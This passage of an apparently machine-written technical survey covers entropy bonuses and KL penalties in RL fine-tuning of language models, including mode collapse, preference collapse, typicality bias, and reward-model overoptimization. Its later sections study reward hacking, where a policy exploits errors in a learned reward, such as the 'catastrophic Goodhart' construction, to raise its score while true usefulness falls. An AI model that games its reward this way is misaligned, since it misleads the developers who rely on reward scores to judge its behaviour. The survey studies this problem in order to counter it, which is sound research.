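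Clip-Cov, a related method, limits the updates directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it over a global entropy bonus but warns that it doesn't prevent every collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a single run in which a 7B model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps of training with Clip-Cov.

Info-GRPO, a method from Hu and colleagues, encourages variety between whole answers instead of between tokens. During training, it adds a line such as "Choosing random seed 7" to the prompt for half of the sampled answers. It rewards entropy on the ordinary prompts and penalizes it more strongly on the seeded ones, so that each seed can lead to a different, low-entropy line of reasoning. For the four models tested, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 0.2, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.9 points higher than with GRPO.

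### Whether more entropy is better

All these methods assume that a model benefits from keeping more entropy, or at least the right kind. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on two model sizes and found that entropy didn't predict which objective produced the most accurate model. In all 12 trained models, failed answers had higher average token entropy than successful ones. A method that preserves entropy may therefore mainly preserve uncertainty in answers that are going wrong. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in accuracy between objectives may be due to chance.

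Researchers can also raise entropy without a bonus. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the limit on increases tends to lower entropy, while the limit on decreases tends to raise it. When Jin and colleagues loosened the limit on increases, entropy at the end of training rose from 0.02 to 0.54, but average accuracy on maths fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) instead penalizes entropy when training on demonstrations, and cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which minimizing entropy improved results in maths, physics and coding.

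Whether a bonus helps also depends on how success is measured. Jin and colleagues tested a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its level before training. Average accuracy on maths rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.4%. The share of maths problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rose more, from 71.3% to 73.8%, which is useful to someone who can check many attempts and keep a correct one. Average accuracy on coding and instruction-following, which weren't part of the training, fell from 21.1% to 18.0%.

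An entropy bonus can also make a model's confidence more informative. After ordinary GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model assigned higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between those probabilities narrowed. Fixed entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this overconfidence, while a negative weight made it worse.

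## The KL penalty as a choice among equally rewarded answers

An entropy bonus pushes a language model towards making all possible texts equally likely, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards the probabilities of its reference model. Developers usually add the penalty to keep the model fluent and to limit the damage from a faulty reward. But when several answers earn the same reward, the penalty also determines how often the trained model gives each one. Training succeeds here if the reward is high, but the model's answers can lose variety. This loss is usually called *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's output on a few of the many acceptable answers.

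### The best policy under the penalty

The formula given earlier for the best policy follows in a few steps. For a single prompt, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so we can put them inside one logarithm:

β E[log (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))]

The numerator doesn't add up to 1 over all the answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a probability distribution,

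p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is p. Dymetman therefore treats this kind of training as matching the target p rather than as maximizing reward with a penalty.

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z:

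π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the trained policy keeps the reference model's ratio, whatever the weight β. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 30% and 3%, and wrong answers the other 67%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy at β = 1 gives A 52% and B 5%. At β = 0.1 it gives them 91% and 9%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering the weight therefore can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one.

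Without the penalty, infinitely many policies are optimal, because any mixture of A and B earns 1. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. One could produce the same distribution by sampling from the reference model and throwing away every wrong answer. For any policy that is always correct,

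KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ filtered model) + log(1/c)

where c is the share of the reference model's answers that are correct. The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model is the one closest to the reference model. In this ideal case, a tiny KL penalty is a true tie-breaker.

Dymetman also points out that β is hard to interpret, because the accuracy it produces depends on the reference model. The best policy's odds of being correct are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds. To get 90% correct answers, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests choosing the accuracy first and calculating β from it.

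### When training misses the filtered model

An example from Dymetman shows what can happen when a policy cannot match the filtered model. The example has five possible answers, and the first three are correct. The reference model gives the five answers probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The table compares four policies, with scores calculated from the objective above. Distance is the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn a policy into the filtered model.

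| Policy | Probabilities (%) | Correct | Distance | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20, 44, 36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 19, 41, 33, 3, 4 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 5, 5, 88, 1, 1 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Single answer | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

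The filtered model scores highest at every weight. But if a network can't represent it, the best of the other three is the near copy at β = 0.1, the lopsided policy at β = 0.05 and the single answer at β = 0.01. As the weight falls, a small advantage in accuracy outweighs larger and larger departures from the reference model.

Dymetman argues that language models are often in this position. A model can memorize one correct answer by learning a single next token at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it has to get the probabilities right wherever correct answers diverge, and for some checkers no model of the usual kind can do so. He predicts the resulting collapse but does not prove it, and he tests the prediction on a model small enough for exact calculation.

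The model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first symbol equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained policy is a bigram model, so it picks the last symbol based only on the second and can't represent the filtered model. The reference model has an entropy of about 3.1 and is correct about 35% of the time. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0.

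| Weight β | Entropy after training | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At the smallest weights, the policy's distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, although a bigram model can get within about 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated reference models. The reward pushes the policy to concentrate. The penalty always pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but at a small weight the pull is too weak to keep it near the intended solution.

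The closer bigram policies are less accurate, though. The one that best covers the filtered model's sequences, for example, is right only 39% of the time, and few developers would accept that in exchange for variety. But some of the collapse was avoidable without losing accuracy, because a bigram policy can always be correct and still use three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222. A suitable mixture of these scores higher than 000 alone at every positive weight, because it is equally accurate and closer to the reference model. The bigram model's limitations therefore explain why a fully correct policy can use only three of the nine correct sequences, but the further drop to one must come from gradient ascent getting stuck at a worse solution.

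Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. The policy had access to both earlier symbols, so it could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when the KL weight was small. Early in training, the steep gain in accuracy drove it towards a single sequence before it could get near the target. Starting training from a solution found at a moderate weight greatly reduced the collapse.

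### More accurate, but with fewer solutions

Larger models trained with verifiable rewards show a related pattern. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) often improves while the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts (pass@k) falls. Dymetman cites studies in which pass@k fell below its level before training.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly on 20% of attempts. With 64 attempts per question, it will almost certainly solve them all. If training makes it always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, but the model now solves only 50 questions, even with 64 attempts at each.

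According to the formula for the best policy, the odds of a correct answer rise at the exact optimum on every question that the reference model can sometimes solve, so pass@k would rise too. When pass@k falls instead, either training has missed the optimum on some questions or it affects new questions differently from those in the training set. *SAGE* describes such training as sharpening the solutions a model already favours rather than discovering new ones.

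### Small differences in reward

So far the acceptable answers have all earned the same reward, but a reward model almost never gives two answers identical scores. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one e^(0.1/β) times as likely as the other after training. At β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, that is more than 10⁴³ times. An entropy bonus with the same weight has the same effect.

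When the higher-scoring answer is also the rarer one, the weight decides which of them dominates. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The two become equally likely when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

As predicted, the common answer was ahead at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. A designer could in principle find the weight that balances two answers, but a single weight generally can't balance many.

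The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper describes this kind of training as "designed to mode collapse". That is a good description when rewards differ and the penalty's weight is small, but it fits equal rewards less well, because the objective then preserves the reference model's balance between answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, across several weights and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. Under the formula, the model should keep the reference ratio, so unless the reference model almost never answered 2, the training process must have added to the imbalance.

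### When people disagree about the best answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a developer may want the model's answers to reflect how opinion divides. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) define success this way in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model should give A 60% of the time and B 40%. They call the extreme failure, in which the model virtually ignores the minority view, *preference collapse*.

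Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split means that A's reward exceeds B's by log 1.5, so the trained model's odds of choosing A are

reference odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the 60/40 preference becomes 98/2. If β is 1 but the reference model gives B 90% of the time and A 10%, the odds are 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6. The trained model then gives A 14% of the time and B 86%, so it produces the minority's preferred answer more often. The output matches every possible split of opinion only when β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another *f*-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

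They then work out which added term R(π) would make the best policy match people's preferences. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the quantity

r + R(π) + πR′(π)

must be the same for every answer. A policy that matches preferences has r = log π plus a constant, which gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

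R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best, and the average of −log π is the entropy. The matching regularizer is therefore an entropy bonus with weight 1 and no reference model.

In practice this ran into the problem from the previous section, that most possible texts are meaningless. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. One answer from the larger Llama-2-7B was just the word "thank" repeated. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

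They tested this conditional version on both models, with three reward scales and three thresholds. To measure the mismatch, they sampled pairs of answers and compared the trained model's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences. The conditional version had a smaller mismatch than the ordinary penalty in all 18 comparisons. The largest improvement they highlight is from 1.16 to 0.68, on OPT-1.3B. However, the better match didn't bring more variety, as entropy was also lower in all 18 comparisons. The conditional version's answers were also usually more than twice as long.

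The measure is also questionable because it compares the probabilities of two exact texts. If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, ten more tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely, whatever opinion it expresses. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain why the reference model's preference between two sampled answers was often close to 0% or 100%. A model could express two opinions equally often, in many different wordings, and still appear to strongly prefer one answer in a particular pair.

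Whether a model should match preferences depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues limit the goal to prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. Even then, each user usually sees only one answer, and matching a 60/40 split means giving 40% of users the less popular one. The case for matching is stronger when someone uses the model to find out what a population thinks. One of their examples is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu.

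### A tie-breaker in the annotators' judgement

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) that annotators comparing two equally correct responses tend to favour the one that is more likely under the base model. This *typicality bias* breaks ties in the preference data, so even a perfectly estimated reward model would learn it.

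Its effect follows from the formula for the best policy. Suppose the learned reward equals the true quality of an answer plus a × log π_ref(y), where a measures the strength of the bias. The ratio between two equally good answers is then

(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(1 + a/β)

If A is ten times as likely as B under the reference model, and both a and β are 0.1, A becomes 100 times as likely as B after training. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the ratio to 10¹¹. A slight bias toward familiar answers can therefore cause severe collapse when the KL penalty is weak, even if the reward model makes no other errors.

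*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu which found that training on demonstrations preserved diversity and that DPO then reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark got answers that all meant the same thing. Part of that loss may be harmless, because TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy and variety in meaning isn't always desirable there.

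Typicality bias can't be the only cause. Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Fine-tuning also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that a model can be more varied than its target, and that training on demonstrations can move it closer to the target whether it starts with too much variety or too little.

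### Does the penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Some researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse, but a policy can collapse even when every answer's probability stays above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the best policy does too, but this doesn't support its conclusion that the policy can't collapse. An answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another can still have a nonzero probability, but it will never appear in practice.

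*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without labels, where a model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It proves that collapsing the reasoning to force agreement adds KL divergence that grows with the length of the reasoning, assuming that collapse changes a fixed share of the tokens by at least a minimum amount. Whether the penalty prevents collapse also depends on its weight. If collapse adds 0.1 to the divergence at each of 1,000 tokens, the total is 100, but a weight of 0.001 reduces the penalty to 0.1, which the reward for agreement could easily exceed.

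*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a heavier penalty, with a weight of 0.04, delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than its own method, which varies the prompt templates. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the model staying too close to its starting point.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward objective, since moving probability to the highest-scoring answer always raises the expected reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts collapse, and needs careful tuning. This agrees with the bigram experiment and explains collapse well when rewards differ. But if several answers earn the same reward, moving probability between them doesn't change the expected reward. Something else has to break the tie, such as the reference model's imbalance, the limits of the network or chance events during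 training.

The paper's fix, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by the probability that the policy gives it, so a rare answer counts for more when it appears. Each update must treat this divisor as a constant. Otherwise, it would cancel the probability of sampling the answer, and the objective would be the same for every policy that gives all answers some probability. With the divisor held constant, the update maximizes Σ r(y) log π(y), and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. For example, two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would get 53% and 47%. The KL penalty can then go back to its original purpose of keeping the model close to the reference.

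### Comparing the repairs

The proposed repairs aim for different mixtures of acceptable answers, so a developer has to decide which mixture is desirable before choosing one.

| Method | Intended shares of acceptable answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty, equal rewards | The reference model's ratio | Rare answers stay rare |
| Matching the filtered model directly | The reference model's ratio | More wrong answers if the network can't represent the target |
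| Matching regularizer (Xiao and colleagues) | In line with people's preferences | Meaningless text |
| Inverse probability scaling | In proportion to reward | Mediocre answers stay common |
| MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Equal | Odd answers that pass the check |

MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards of answers that score above a threshold. It picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, z, and gives each of the others a reward of

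r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

In the example with A at 30% and B at 3%, B's reward at β = 0.1 rises from 1 to 1.23, which makes the two answers equally likely. On the task of producing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both numbers about equally often and were as accurate as runs with ordinary training.

The results on realistic tasks are more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. GRPO produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, and two versions of MARA produced 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA's answers also scored higher on a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning didn't improve. In a drug discovery task, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but these fell into about the same number of structurally different groups.

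Equal shares are also a risky target when a checker grades only the final answer, because most texts that end in the correct answer are gibberish. Entropy bonuses have the same problem. MARA avoids it in practice because it adjusts only the texts that the model samples, and a fluent model rarely produces gibberish.

Another approach changes the divergence. The ordinary penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), the *reverse* KL, which rises only slightly when the policy drops a rare answer. In the same example, a policy that is always correct raises its divergence by only 0.10 if it abandons B. At a weight of 0.01, that reduces the penalized reward by 0.001. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), becomes infinite if the policy drops any answer that the reference model gives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution that training finds,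 and proposes matching a distribution over many solutions instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction of the KL is the main cause. They show that the best policy under a forward KL penalty also keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, and that a flexible enough model can cover several kinds of answer under either a forward or a reverse penalty. The two positions are partly compatible, because a penalty can make answers less likely to be lost by accident during training without changing the balance between them in the best policy.

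Experimental results are mixed. Dymetman reports that Li, Zhou and colleagues found that forward KL and a related divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on maths with Qwen3-1.7B, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

Dymetman prefers to aim at the filtered model itself, by minimizing the forward KL, KL(filtered model ‖ π). The forward KL is finite for ordinary language models, whereas the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives a wrong answer. Minimizing the forward KL requires samples from the filtered model, which take a lot of compute to obtain when correct answers are rare. Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, tried a range of divergences between the two directions. Those closer to forward KL gave more diversity, and the choice of divergence traded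 precision against coverage. The bigram policy that was right only 39% of the time is an extreme case of the same trade-off.

Developers can also weaken or remove the penalty. *SAGE* notes that this can improve pass@k, but often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1. Its method keeps the penalty and adjusts the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning, to make less common approaches more likely.

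If the imbalance comes from the preference data, it makes sense to change the data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. DivPO selects high-quality but rare responses for training, Spectrum Tuning trains on varied valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy for typicality bias, needs no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A typical list of jokes contains different jokes, so even a model that favours typical responses produces some variety.

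Most of verbalized sampling's effect may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.4% of the answers with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while verbalized sampling covered 89.3% and 77.6%. When the wording was otherwise the same, asking for probabilities raised coverage in three of four comparisons and lowered it in the other.

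## The KL penalty as protection against an imperfect reward

Besides choosing among equally rewarded answers, a KL penalty can limit the damage from errors in a learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls this the penalty's main purpose in RLHF. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, so its scores are most reliable for answers similar to those. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which typically wrote the answers that were compared.

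The success condition here is a high true reward, not a high learned one, so the penalty guards the goal and does more than break ties. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 50%, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. A is good, with a true reward of 1, while B and C are bad, with true rewards of 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but its training data didn't include C, which it scores at 1.5. The formula for the best policy under the penalty then gives:

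| Weight β | A | B | C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.49 | 0.02 |

Each reduction in the KL penalty's weight raises the learned reward, but the true reward peaks and then falls almost to zero. A designer who only wants to break ties can make the weight as small as possible, though here that would remove the protection against an imperfect reward.

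The penalty also contains no information about which answers are bad. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out for faulty checkers, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If the reference model had given C a probability of 10% and B 40%, the policy at β = 0.3 would choose C 51% of the time.

### The true reward rises and then falls

The decline in true reward under continued training is called *overoptimization*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying people to grade answers throughout training, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of these labels. Gao and colleagues then tracked the gold score as they optimized language models against the proxies,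 using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and returns to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score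 peaked at almost the same divergence.

Only one set of experiments included a KL penalty. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. In this setup, then, a penalty could keep a run from going past the peak gold score but couldn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

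DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How far the data let a policy move

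Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a developer should allow for a given amount of preference data. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), on average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and only a share p of these are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the divergence allowed, this leads to the bound

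gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so allowing a divergence above 5.3 can't raise the bound. A hundredfold increase in data, to a million comparisons, raises the logarithm to 9.9 but the largest possible gain only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

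To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from the reference model instead of training a policy, so the experiments leave out any problems that training causes.

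### Errors with light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can protect against any kind of error in the reward. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's usefulness and X is the error. Their result depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

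When usefulness and error have light tails, a weaker penalty can bring real gains. Suppose the two are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution under the reference model. The best policy under the penalty raises the average of each by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 0.25, so half of the increase in reward is real usefulness. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero.

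With heavy tails, a policy can earn a huge reward at almost no KL cost. Their construction chooses a high threshold t, raises the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, and scales down all the others. The favoured answers contribute more than c to the average reward, because each scores above t and their share is c/t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the share of the reference model's answers that score above t. The table compares a heavy tail, P(U > t) = 1/t³, with a light one, e⁻ᵗ, for c = 10.

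| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy's average reward is about 16.5 in the last row, compared with 1.5 for the reference model. The policy behaves normally 99.9% of the time and gives an answer with an extremely high score 0.1% of the time. If those scores come from errors in the reward, the policy is no more useful than the reference model. A larger c increases the reward further, and the KL penalty is still negligible if the threshold is high enough. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

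Training might never find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing. A bounded reward rules out the problem, but bounding can introduce other errors. For example, clipping a trading agent's rewards can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, leaving the agent no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

To see whether existing reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined one based on Pythia 1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama but gain only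 about 0.026 in reward, which is little reward for so large a divergence. They couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails also aren't enough if the error depends on usefulness. In an example based on one of theirs, usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when usefulness is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Errors average zero at every level of usefulness, but nearly all the answers with extreme scores come from the middle range, so selecting for higher scores can't raise average usefulness much above 1. Dependence may also explain the decline in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed, since they note that independent, normally distributed noise would slow the score's rise but never reverse it. Kwa and colleagues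 suggest that answers with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike.

### A penalty that grows faster

In the opening example, a policy at β = 0.05 made C nearly a thousand times as likely as before. The KL penalty permits this because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak to prevent overoptimization and add the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the ratio itself:

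χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½(E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1)

The average is over the policy's answers. For a policy that always answers C, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 499.5. Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared divergence because it bounds how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. Up to a constant, the error on the policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times the error on the reference model's answers.

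If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone can let an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With both penalties, the limit is a factor of roughly 11. In the opening example at β = 0.05, using both would give A a probability of 99% and C 1%, for a true reward of 0.99 instead of 0.02.

A KL weight of 0.3 also worked well in that example, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which every KL weight works poorly. The reference model gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, like all the remaining answers. The data may well include neither rare answer, so the reward model can confuse the two. If it does and n = 100, the best KL weight gives a true reward of about 0.42, while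 the combined penalty gives 0.47 at β = 0.1. As n grows, the KL method approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially more slowly than the combined penalty does. Adding a term to DPO that favours the reference model's answers doesn't solve this problem either.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline:

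| Weight β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard DPO setup, and the difference there is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues' method tolerates long training and small weights much better than DPO, though they tested it on only one task and one small model. Its performance also declined after four passes at the larger weight.

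### When the reference policy's variance collapses

A KL penalty also assumes that the reference policy is a good guide. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots for which this assumption fails. The penalty's purpose in their setting is to speed up learning by keeping the robot close to an expert's behaviour. Developers first fit a reference policy to demonstrations. In each state, a neural network outputs the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of a normal distribution over actions. If the policy in training has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence for one action is

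KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

If the means differ by 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 when σ₀ = 0.1 but about 1,300 when σ₀ = 0.01. The term (action − μ₀)/σ₀² in the gradient also becomes 100 times larger.

The reference policy should have a large variance in states far from the demonstrations, where its predictions are unreliable. Rudner and colleagues found that the network's variance instead collapsed towards zero in those states, so the penalty was strongest where the reference policy was least reliable.

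They confirmed the effect by taking a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of optimal performance and varying only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the divergence and the gradients exploded, and returns collapsed or grew more slowly. Still smaller variances caused numerical overflow. Neither adding an entropy term when fitting the reference policy nor averaging several networks prevented the collapse. Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite, but the penalty still pulls the robot towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

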